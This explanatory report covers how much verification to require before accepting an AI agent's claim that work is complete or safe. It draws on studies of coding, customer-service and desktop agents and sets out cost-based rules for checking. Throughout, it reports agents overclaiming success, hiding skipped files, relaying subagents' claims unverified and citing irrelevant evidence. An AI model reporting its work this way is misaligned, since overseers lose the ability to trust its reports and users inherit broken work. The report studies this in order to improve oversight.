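# How much verification to require before accepting an AI system's report that work is complete or safe

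## What does an AI system's report claim, and what counts as checking it?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it open and edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. It works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. When it stops, it writes a report, usually its final message, on what it did and the current state of the work, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. Most of the evidence on that decision comes from software, where researchers can compare the report with a surviving record of the work.

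Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an introduction to one widely used coding agent, gives an example. A user types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The tests make up a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run one part of the software and compare its output with the expected result. The edit is a code change, which programmers also call a diff or, when they submit it for others to approve, a pull request. If an accepted change turns out badly, a programmer can revert (undo) it, and researchers often count reverts as a measure of error.

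The transcript behind the report is a step-by-step record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and what each tool returned. Claude Code saves it to a file on the user's machine. Few people read it through. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action an agent takes, so the report often becomes the main account of what has changed.

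In one of their cases, a server kept failing because tables were missing from its database. When the user asked for a repair, the agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables and wrote: "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." (The indexers are the parts of the program that were failing.) The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to the routine only after the user objected, and found that it discarded every instruction meant for the database. The instructions came in chunks that each began with a comment (a note for human readers), and the routine discarded any chunk that began with one.

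The case comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 real working sessions from developers who had agreed to have them logged. Each session alternates between a user's requests and an agent's tool calls and text, with links to the code that the developer finally kept. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of that code. The developers are early adopters working in public, and Yang and colleagues looked only for cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the fault, so errors that nobody noticed are missing.

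The agent in the database case need not have intended to deceive anyone. It did edit the code, and what it did next fits a pattern that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes across thousands of sessions. In this pattern, an agent claims that work is complete when it is only partly done or has not been verified.

### Four claims in one message

A report as short as "Done" can mean that the AI system carried out certain steps, that the task is complete, that the result is correct, and that the change is safe to use. Each of these claims needs different evidence, so confirming one does not confirm the others.

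In the database case, the claim about steps was true. The new calls were in the code, and anyone could have confirmed this by comparing the report with the transcript and the code change. This is the easiest of the four claims to check, though agents do get it wrong. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, includes four final reports in which agents vouched for code that, according to the record, had never run in its final form.

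Checking completion means comparing the request with what the agent delivered, item by item. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent did real work without fulfilling the request. It merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user had wanted a particular pull request updated, and that pull request drew on a contributor's own copy of the project. The agent had uploaded to the main copy instead, so the pull request still showed conflicts.

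The database repair was complete in a narrow sense, because the code now called the table-creating routine before the indexers started, as planned. In a wider sense, a repair is complete only once the fault is gone, so it is either both complete and correct or neither. The distinction between completion and correctness is most useful in the narrow sense, where completion means that each requested piece of work exists where it should, and correctness means that it does what it is for.

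The claim of correctness, which was the one the user cared about, was false. Restarting the server showed this, and listing the database's tables would have shown it too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, also separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, applies this test to simulated customer service. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. Advani calls this false success and distinguishes it from honest failure, where the agent admits that it could not do the job.

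An agent that checks its own work can miss this partly because some mistakes produce no error message. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) examined agents that operate business software by writing code. A wrong field name or a malformed command stopped the program at once, but a poor business decision or a breach of policy usually caused no error, and the agents almost always reported success. The database routine also failed without an error, because it sent no instructions for the database to reject.

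Even if the routine had created the tables and stopped the errors, making the claim of correctness true, the change could still have been unsafe. A routine that runs at every start might, if written slightly differently, empty tables that already hold customers' data, though there is no sign of that in the actual case. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example of a hidden risk. An agent working on Django, a common framework for building websites, recognised that with certain custom types of user account, a password change followed by a visit from another device could produce a server error instead of an ordinary logout. The agent did not convey this in its progress reports.

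A claim of safety is the hardest to check because no single observation can settle it. The evidence has to cover conditions that nobody happened to try, other programs that depend on the code, and what anyone could do if something went wrong, which varies a great deal. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic warns that the snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. If a report wrongly says the work is safe, a user may lose a few minutes restoring an edited file, but may lose the data in a live database.

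A later one of the four claims can also be true when an earlier one is false. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on what they call corrupt success, where the final state is right although the agent skipped a required policy check or invented a communication. Someone who checked only the database would miss this.

### Three decisions and two errors

Whoever receives a report can accept it as it stands, reject it and send the work back, or check it first. Checking delays the decision to accept or reject the report but provides better evidence for making it.

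Accepting a report can be a mistake, and so can rejecting it. False acceptance is accepting an untrue report. If the user in the database case had released the repair without restarting the server, the next person to run the program would have hit the fault. False rejection is rejecting sound work. It is easier to overlook because nothing breaks, but someone redoes a job that was already right, or a useful change is never adopted.

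A report can be false even when the work is fine. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, but it had created only four new files, so the true total was 10. A reviewer would have been right to disbelieve the number, but throwing out the four files because of it would have been a false rejection. The sensible response was to correct the count, including in the project's status file, where a later agent might have taken the wrong number for fact.

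Checks that demand too much also wrongly reject some claims. Yang and colleagues built an automatic detector of false claims. In one case it objected to an agent's statement that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The human annotators accepted the statement.

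Relying on agents to admit their own errors is a poor alternative to checking their reports. Tang and colleagues extracted 16,118 episodes of friction between developers and coding agents, including false reports. Only 9.33% of these episodes had a resolution visible in the logs. Of those resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer objected, and 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself. The sample is biased towards this result because it includes only episodes in which a developer pushed back, which leaves out faults that an agent caught before anyone complained.

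### The checks, from cheapest to dearest

A check is any act that compares a report with evidence other than the report itself. Asking the agent whether it is sure does not qualify, since the answer is one more report. The user's challenge in the database case helped because it sent the agent back to the code, and the code settled the matter. The usual checks, in rough order of cost, are these:

1. Reading the report: a person compares the agent's account with the original request and looks for gaps, hedges and contradictions.
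2. Reading the transcript: a person or a program compares each claim with the recorded commands and their results.
3. Rerunning the tests: someone other than the agent runs the test suite on the final version of the code change.
4. Inspecting the result: someone looks at the thing the work was meant to alter, for instance by restarting the server or looking up the booking.
5. Independent review: a person or a second AI system with no part in the work examines it for errors.
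6. Formal proof: engineers produce a mathematical proof, which a computer can verify, that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers.
7. Trial use with a way back: an organisation gives the change to a few users or runs it on a copy of the real system, watches what happens, and keeps the means to revert it.

The order is only approximate. Rerunning an existing test suite may take less of a person's time than reading a long transcript, and a restart can take a minute. Anthropic ranks methods of checking similarly. Checks by ordinary code are fast and cheap but brittle. Checks by a language model handle open-ended work better, but they cost more and vary from run to run. Human experts give the best judgements but are slow and expensive. A more demanding check doesn't always settle more. The user's restart exposed the database fault, which a proof that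 the indexers handled their queries properly would have missed.

Reading the report hardly counts as a check by the definition above, except to the extent that the reader compares it with the request. To measure how much such a reader misses, Xu and colleagues wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks, such as what failed, what was left undone and what risks remained. A language model answered 52.0% of them correctly from the agent's accumulated reports and 92.7% from the full record. The gap persisted in 30 repairs that passed tests the agent had never seen, where the figures at the end of the work were 57.1% and 91.9%. Much of the loss came from matters that the reports mentioned in too little detail to answer the questions. The reader here was a model, not a person. The questions covered facts of every sort, but the gap was about the same size among those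 that two other models had labelled relevant to a supervisor.

One remedy is to have the agent put its evidence in the report. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends asking for the test output, the command and what it returned, or a screenshot, because reviewing evidence is faster than repeating the work. This helps if the evidence bears on the claim. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent cut a code-checking tool's output down to a line stating that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean". That line showed that the tool had run, but not that it had found no problems, and a later run turned up a formatting error. In a further case, an agent reported that a new fix was live and healthy. The health result was real, but it came from the previous version, which was still running. The reader therefore needs to ask whether each piece of evidence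 concerns this version of the work, and whether it would have looked different if the claim were false.

More than a third of the 435 reports that Yang and colleagues sampled contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Given such errors, some engineers would not let an agent decide whether its own work is complete. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) proposes a rule for systems that manage many agents at once. An agent's own report can move a job only as far as "outcome ready", and the job becomes complete only on independently observed evidence. Independence is the hard part of this rule to satisfy. A check is independent when its errors do not come from the same source as the errors in the work, and adding a second reader does not guarantee this. Anthropic suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result, so that the agent that did the work does not grade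 it. But a fresh model that reads only the first one's summary starts with the same omissions, and a test that an agent bases on the same mistaken assumption as its code will pass even though the code is wrong.

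## How often are these reports false?

Published rates of false reports range from about 6% to 90%, largely because researchers divide by different totals. Some divide by all of an agent's runs, and others only by the runs that failed. Someone who receives a report of success needs to know what share of such reports are false. Few studies publish that figure, but several give the counts needed to calculate it.

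### Reviews that skipped files

Checking whether an agent opened a file is easier than checking whether its code works. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) uses this difference to build a benchmark called OverclaimBench. The paper defines overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of the finished work.

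The agents received five collections of between 100 and 519 files and wrote a one-page brief on each. In one task they audited the security of a billing service, and in another they judged whether a set of mathematical proofs was ready for sign-off. Every collection fitted within each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so lack of room doesn't explain why agents skipped files. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results. A language model then compared each report with the list of untouched files and recorded whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or claimed a complete review. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so an agent that didn't mention a gap had omitted information the user had requested.

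Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models. Eight ran in their makers' own coding products, and the other four, which are open-weight (anyone can download them), ran in Claude Code. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading report. This rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

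While 152 reports admitted a gap, 988 disclosed none, and 622 of those (63%) described incomplete reviews. A recipient who took the absence of a warning as a sign of full coverage would therefore have been wrong more often than right. This share ranged from 46% (Claude Fable 5) to 80% (GPT-5.6-terra) for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks that involved code. All 34 of its reports that disclosed no gap described incomplete reviews. Even among the 366 reviews not counted as incomplete, the agent had read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of cases.

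Skipping files mattered because the researchers had planted defects in them. For each run, they checked whether the report identified each defect in that run's collection. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defect in 720 of 1,237 checks (58.2%), compared with 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) for runs that touched every file. Runs that didn't mention the gap missed 42.0%. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but readers could see from those reports that the review was incomplete.

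These percentages pool different models and tasks of varying difficulty, so the gap between 58.2% and 32.4% doesn't isolate the effect of overclaiming. The link between seeing the evidence for a defect and reporting it is much firmer. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had missed some or all of it.

Smyth and colleagues then tested whether agents would do better with subagents, which are agents that take on parts of a job and send back their findings. Six Claude and GPT models performed the same five tasks in a total of 1,200 runs. The researchers told the models to hand substantive parts of the review to subagents in half of the runs, and not to in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and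 the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600.

With subagents, the models admitted the gap in only 12 of 195 incomplete reviews, compared with 66 of 342 without them, so the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The rise came from the Claude models, as the GPT models hardly ever admitted a gap in either condition. Even so, reports that disclosed no gap were more reliable with subagents, because more of the reviews were complete. Of these reports, 183 of 588 (31%) were incomplete with subagents, compared with 276 of 534 (52%) without them. The main agent may have admitted fewer gaps because it had no information about what its subagents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote, that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

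These rates may not hold for agents' work in general, as the researchers warn. Five tasks are a small sample, however often agents repeat them. The researchers also designed the tasks to elicit the behaviour, using large collections, nested folders and defects whose evidence was spread across several files, because simpler collections did not reliably produce it. They refined the tasks mainly by running Claude Opus on them, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The 63% figure comes from long, tedious reviews, in which an agent has many opportunities to stop early.

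### Reports from real working sessions

The closest measurement for ordinary work comes from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' sessions. Yang and colleagues picked 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that fell within their scope. One researcher compared each report's claims with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records supported. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 of those contained three or more.

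A single overstated detail was enough to count a long report among the 162, so individual claims were more reliable than whole reports. Each report contained roughly six checkable claims. Judging by the accuracy figures Yang and colleagues publish for their automatic detector, about one claim in five was unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as the share in their sample, not as an estimate for the whole collection. They could not settle some claims from the surviving records but kept the reports containing them in the total, so the true share may be higher. Results may also differ for companies' private code, since the sample came from public projects.

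To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the same researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims from the cases in which agents had admitted a fault. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. In 110 claims, the agent described the work as complete or correct although a required part was missing. In another 71, the change did not work under a condition that the agent had said it would cover. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding, but the search page still requested 100 at a time. In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. After a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a stand-in for the real program, one agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

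In the other categories, agents misreported what a command or check had shown in 45 claims, credited real work to the wrong source, object or version in 28, and gave a wrong or unsupported technical explanation in 42. Some claims fell into more than one category. In one faulty explanation, an agent blamed a particular audio component for a program's silence, though none of its observations had isolated that component. These proportions reflect what users noticed, and users probably complain more about a program that still fails than about a wrong count in a summary. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than it does here.

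Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 further turns from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. A minority of long cases raised these averages. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases involved more than 32 minutes of activity. These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user's next message, and therefore most of the time users spent reading and testing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though the broken software may account for some of the difference.

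Smyth and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues examined a larger set of 20,574 sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they found. That figure is a share of developers' complaints, so it does not show how often reports are false.

Complaints are likely to miss some of the errors that matter most. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated ways agents can fail the people who delegate to them, including misrepresenting what they did. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues also found that neither Reddit posts nor users' unprompted recollections were a reliable guide to how common each failure was.

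Anthropic and OpenAI also track false reports in their system cards, which describe their models' capabilities and risks. The cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. Smyth and colleagues quote these categories without rates, so the quoted passages don't help establish how common false reports are.

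### Failed tasks that agents reported as done

Judging reports by hand is slow. In a simulated environment, a program can check whether the task succeeded by inspecting the final state of a database or desktop, so samples can be much larger.

One of Advani's two test environments was tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, where agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of the failures (35.6%), the agent said in its closing message that it had done the job. In 753 it admitted that it had not, and the remaining 361 messages were unclear. Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and the results matched human labels for 91.5% of a sample of 200.

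The share of failures that agents reported as successes varied widely by model and setting. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. Nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks were false successes, compared with only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Agents may be less likely to claim a fix when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, and it produced just 15 false successes.

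The other environment, AppWorld, simulates personal apps for things like email, payments and shopping. When the agent finishes, it writes either "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a verdict, agents had marked 1,425 (75.8%) as successful. Advani excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without giving a verdict. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, are now several generations old.

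*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that operated a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, using the same 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The stronger agent, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 tasks, and 64 of its 331 completion claims (19.3%) were false. The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 tasks, and 118 of its 214 completion claims (55.1%) were false.

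Claims from the stronger agent were more reliable because it failed less often, but it was no better at recognising its failures. Of its 71 failed runs, 64 ended in a claim of success, six ran out of steps and one was stopped by a content filter. It had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model, whereas the weaker agent declared failure 142 times. The stronger agent's preliminary check did refuse 20 of the 27 impossible tasks before work began, and it refused none that could be done.

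The two agents differ in design as well as capability, so comparing them cannot show that more capable models admit less. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often agents hid incomplete reviews.

Agents can also make false reports because they receive false information from their environment. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered copies of seven websites so that the usual way of completing a task no longer worked, but a competent user could still find another. In 504 runs, the altered site returned a forged success response and left its data unchanged. Agents failed 70% of these runs. One agent requested a return for a purchase, received the forged confirmation and declared itself finished at the fifth step without checking the order's status.

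Across all the alterations, between 54% and 85% of the runs that the six main agents declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. The alterations don't explain all of these failures, because the same agents failed between 28% and 67% of the tasks on the original sites. When Yin and colleagues altered the site, people's success rate at the first attempt fell by 10.0 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, compared with an average fall of 22.9 points for the agents on the full set.

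### Why the rates differ

A reader can reconcile many of these figures by separating how often agents fail from how often they disguise a failure. Suppose that a share *f* of runs fail, that a share *m* of the failed runs end in a report of success, and that a share *c* of the successful runs do. The share of success reports that are false is then

*fm* / (*fm* + (1 − *f*)*c*)

Four of the measurements give enough counts to fill in the table. A file review counts as failed if the agent left a file untouched, and as reported successful if the report disclosed no gap. For customer service, the last column assumes that the agent reported success after every successful run.

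| Agents and task | Runs that failed | Failed runs reported as successful | False success reports among all runs | False success reports among all success reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models reviewing files (Smyth and colleagues) | 67.9% | 80.4% | 54.6% | 63.0% |
| Eight model families in customer service (Advani) | 17.5% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Stronger desktop agent (Kumar and colleagues) | 19.7% | 90.1% | 17.7% | 19.3% |
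| Weaker desktop agent (Kumar and colleagues) | 68.7% | 47.6% | 32.7% | 55.1% |

The stronger desktop agent reported success on a larger share of its failed runs than the weaker one did, but a smaller share of its success reports were false. The first measure matters to a developer who wants to know whether an agent recognises its failures, and the second to a user who has just read "Done". The customer-service agents and the stronger desktop agent failed at similar rates, but the desktop agent's success reports were nearly three times as likely to be false because it never admitted a failure.

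Harder tasks make false reports more likely even if an agent's habits stay the same. If the file-reviewing agents had skipped something in only 10% of runs, but hidden their omissions at the same rate, about 8% of their unqualified reports would have been false instead of 63%. Similarly, in the desktop results, the stronger agent was right 88% of the time when it claimed completion within ten steps, but only 41% of the time when it did so after more than fifty. An average measured mostly on short tasks will therefore overstate how reliable reports on long tasks are.

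Differences in definition explain much of the remaining variation. OverclaimBench requires an agent to read only one line, but it counts failing to mention a gap in the review as misleading. If it counted only explicit false claims of a complete review, its rate would fall from 54.6% to 35.9% of all runs. That is close to the 37.24% reported by Yang and colleagues, but they counted any false or unsupported claim, on any subject, anywhere in a report. Kumar and colleagues treated partly finished tasks as failures, so some of the 64 false claims concern work that was mostly done. Yin and colleagues counted the action that ends a run, which an agent can take without saying that it has succeeded. Advani's 7% would rise to about 11% if all the unclear messages were false claims of success.

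The most useful rate for deciding whether to accept a report is the share of the same agent's success claims that proved false on tasks of similar length and difficulty. Without such a record, 7% is a reasonable guess only for work that rarely fails, and a guess closer to 50% is better for long reviews.

### Why agents overclaim

The leading explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding responses that score well with human or automatic graders. On an easy task, a model that reports success has usually done the work. A long task takes many more steps, but reporting success takes no more effort than before. If graders see only the final report, a confident account of half-finished work can score as well as real completion, and possibly better than an honest account of what is missing. Smyth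 and colleagues describe this as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measure of a goal without achieving the goal.

They also offer a second version, called goal misgeneralisation, that requires no mistakes by the graders. The training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to finish tasks would then have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to say they were finished, and the two would behave differently only on harder work. If this version is right, developers need to add training tasks on which models are likely to fall short, whereas if graders are being fooled, they need to see the transcript as well as the report.

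The most direct evidence concerns o3, an older OpenAI model that made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench still contained misleading reports. This doesn't establish that the training was useless, because the benchmark includes no earlier OpenAI model for comparison, and admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to skipping part of a task that could be done.

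Other evidence shows that graders reward output for appearing correct. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to evaluators without a matching gain in correctness, and Advani found that AI judges also tend to accept confident wording. Yang and colleagues describe a model trained to simulate software environments that learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge but not its accuracy. This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but it does not show that such rewards caused the overclaiming in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues say that testing the link was beyond the scope of their study.

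The desktop transcripts fit the same account, because they contain doubts that the agents left out of their reports. During one failed run, the stronger agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then declared the task done. In 61 of its 64 false completion claims, it mentioned no obstacle. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, and they note that talk of changing course was also common in successful runs (45%, compared with 83% of failed runs).

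Some false reports look more like ordinary mistakes. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a planted error. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form without noting the change, then certified the proof. It also reported in these runs that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof. More reasoning does not necessarily prevent this sort of error. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview had been trained specifically to reason, yet it had the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service tests. In its reasoning, it tended to conclude that an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

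Rewarding candour would do little about mistakes an agent has not noticed. An agent that has accepted a forged confirmation, or mistaken a faulty proof for a sound one, does not know it has a failure to admit. It can only find the error by checking the order or the proof itself again.

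## When is a check worth its cost?

Looking up an order takes a minute, while working through a mathematical proof can take an expert all day. Whether either check is worth doing depends on what it costs and how much loss it is likely to prevent. A first estimate needs four quantities:

- *p*: the chance that the report is false
- *d*: the chance that the check reveals a false report
- *L*: the loss from accepting a false report
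- *c*: the cost of the check, including any delay

Accepting the report unchecked costs *pL* on average. Checking first costs *c* every time, and the loss still occurs if the report is false and the check misses it, which adds *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. The check therefore prevents an average loss of *pdL*, and it pays when

*pdL* > *c*

Suppose that one report in ten is false, and that a check catches 70% of the false ones and takes $40 worth of a programmer's time. The check then catches a false report 7% of the time, so it breaks even when accepting a false report would cost about $571 ($40 divided by 0.07). It isn't worth running to prevent a $50 documentation error, where it saves $3.50 on average, but it is worth running to prevent a $50,000 outage, where it saves $3,500 on average.

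*L* should include only the loss that early discovery would prevent. If a fault costs $300 to repair no matter when someone finds it, that $300 is not part of *L*.

The formula also helps choose between checks. Restarting a server might take $2 worth of someone's time and reveal 30% of false reports. It would break even at a loss of $67, so it is worth doing for many small jobs that don't justify the $40 check.

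### Second checks, false alarms and shared errors

Once a report has passed a check, it is more likely to be true, which leaves less for another check to find. Of 1,000 reports in the example, 100 are false. The check catches 70 of them, so 30 of the 930 reports that pass are false, or 3.2%. A second check that is equally good and independent pays only if the loss exceeds about $1,770. The bar keeps rising with each further check of the same quality:

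| Checks already passed | Chance that the report is false | Loss at which another $40 check breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $571 |
| 1 | 3.2% | $1,770 |
| 2 | 1.0% | $5,770 |
| 3 | 0.3% | $19,100 |
| 4 | 0.09% | $63,500 |

With $50,000 at stake, four such checks would pay but a fifth would not.

These figures assume that sound work always passes. If the check wrongly faults a share *f* of sound work, and each false alarm costs *R*, the check pays when

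*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fR*

If 10% of sound work fails the check and each false alarm causes $200 of needless rework, the average cost of checking a report rises by $18 and the break-even loss rises to about $829. Of every 1,000 reports, 160 fail the check, and 90 of those describe sound work. Rejecting everything that fails would send back more sound work than faulty work, so it makes sense to investigate an alarm before acting on it.

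The break-even loss can rise much further when two checks tend to miss the same errors. The 30 false reports that get past the first check are the ones it is worst at catching, and a similar check may miss most of them too. If a second $40 check catches only 20% of them, it breaks even at a loss of $6,200 instead of $1,770. If it misses everything the first check missed, no loss is large enough to justify it. A different kind of check that still catches 70% of the remaining false reports would be a better buy even at $100, because it breaks even at about $4,430.

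### A cheap score and two thresholds

So far we have assumed that every report is equally likely to be false. In practice, some look more doubtful than others, and a quick automatic check can pick out the ones that deserve a more demanding check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out how to do this for a language model's answers to problems. The same reasoning applies to an agent's reports.

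The cheap check gives each answer a score *w* between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the answer is right. The expensive check settles the question and costs one unit. If a false acceptance costs *a* units and a false rejection costs *b*, the average costs of the three options are:

- accept without the expensive check: *a*(1 − *w*)
- reject without the expensive check: *bw*
- run the expensive check: 1

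Accepting costs less than the expensive check when *w* is above 1 − 1/*a*, and rejecting costs less than the expensive check when *w* is below 1/*b*. Between these thresholds, the check costs the least.

Suppose a check costs one unit, a false acceptance costs 100 and a false rejection costs five. The best policy is then to accept answers that score above 0.99, reject those below 0.20 and check the rest. An answer that scores 0.95 still needs checking, because accepting it would cost five units on average. Rejecting an answer that scores 0.10 costs only half a unit on average, which is less than the check.

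If mistakes are minor enough, the middle band disappears, because it exists only when 1/*b* is no greater than 1 − 1/*a*. For example, if a false acceptance loses 1.5 units and a false rejection loses two, no score justifies the expensive check, and the best policy is to accept answers that score above about 0.43 and reject those that score below it.

These thresholds depend on the score being calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are right, and so on across the scale. The score also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. If nine answers in ten are right, a score of 0.9 for every answer is calibrated, but in the example it would send every answer to the expensive check. An agent's own claim of success would be a poor score, since agents often claim success after failing.

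### Setting the thresholds from experience

Few users will have a calibrated score, so Kiyani and colleagues also provide an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The user sets one limit on the share of wrong answers the algorithm accepts and another on the share of right answers it rejects. When the more thorough check shows that an answer is wrong, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers the threshold slightly if not. With a 5% limit, the basic upward step is 19 times the downward one, so the threshold tends to settle where about 5% of wrong answers score above it.

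The algorithm also sends a random sample of high-scoring answers to the expensive check. Without these audits, a threshold set too low could let errors through indefinitely, because nobody would learn that the accepted answers were wrong. A team that checks only suspicious reports has the same problem, because the errors it finds don't show how many remain in the reports it accepted without checking.

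Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, where the quick check scored each digit as the model placed it. With the thorough check run on every digit, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and needed 5.32 thorough checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1% and needed 2.87. With the quick check's scores alone, it solved 33.6%. On the hardest of their math problems, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with two thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when everything was checked thoroughly.

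The savings were smaller on hard problems because the lightweight score was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the easiest set, right answers averaged 0.90 and wrong ones 0.33. On the hardest, the averages were 0.64 and 0.26. Hard tasks therefore tend to need more resource-intensive checks per answer, in addition to producing more errors.

The experiments used older models, and their expensive checks had access to the correct answers. Someone reviewing an agent's code has no answer key, so even an expensive check can miss errors.

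A 15% limit on false acceptance means that the algorithm should accept no more than 15% of the *wrong* answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose the algorithm accepts every right answer and 15% of the wrong ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, about 1.6% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If 63% are wrong, as in the file reviews described earlier, the figure is about 20%.

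The mathematical guarantee is also loose when the record is short. After 1,000 wrong answers, with one confident decision in ten audited and a step size of 0.05, it allows a false acceptance rate about 35 percentage points above the limit (at 95% confidence). But when tested on the mathematics problems with a 5% limit, the algorithm accepted between 4.7% and 5.3% of wrong answers.

The same method did much worse when the scoring of answers was weaker. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) ran it on four sets of mathematics, logic and trivia questions, using one of two small language models to score the answers. They set a 20% limit on the share of wrong answers accepted, but the method accepted between 26% and 84%. On one set of mathematics problems, both small models gave wrong answers an average score of more than 0.8.

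Hajihashemi and Shen's alternative chooses between the two models for each answer and learns from the expensive checks which one to use. It also considers whether the answer agrees with the generating model's other answers to the same question. This method accepted 14% to 20% of wrong answers, at 26% to 37% of the cost of running the expensive check every time. Using a single model cost 27% to 40%, so the main gain was in reliability. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from switching models and how much from the agreement signal. Each set had only 200 to 600 problems.

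Some checks test whether an agent's work is good enough overall, for example whether the share of its programs that are correct exceeds a required level. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that chooses an AI judge, a human reviewer or both for each item. In its simulations, the method relied almost entirely on humans when human review was cheap, and on the AI judge when human review was very expensive. Mixing the two saved the most when the price of human review was between these extremes, up to 36% compared with the cheaper of the two used alone.

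### Where the estimates can mislead

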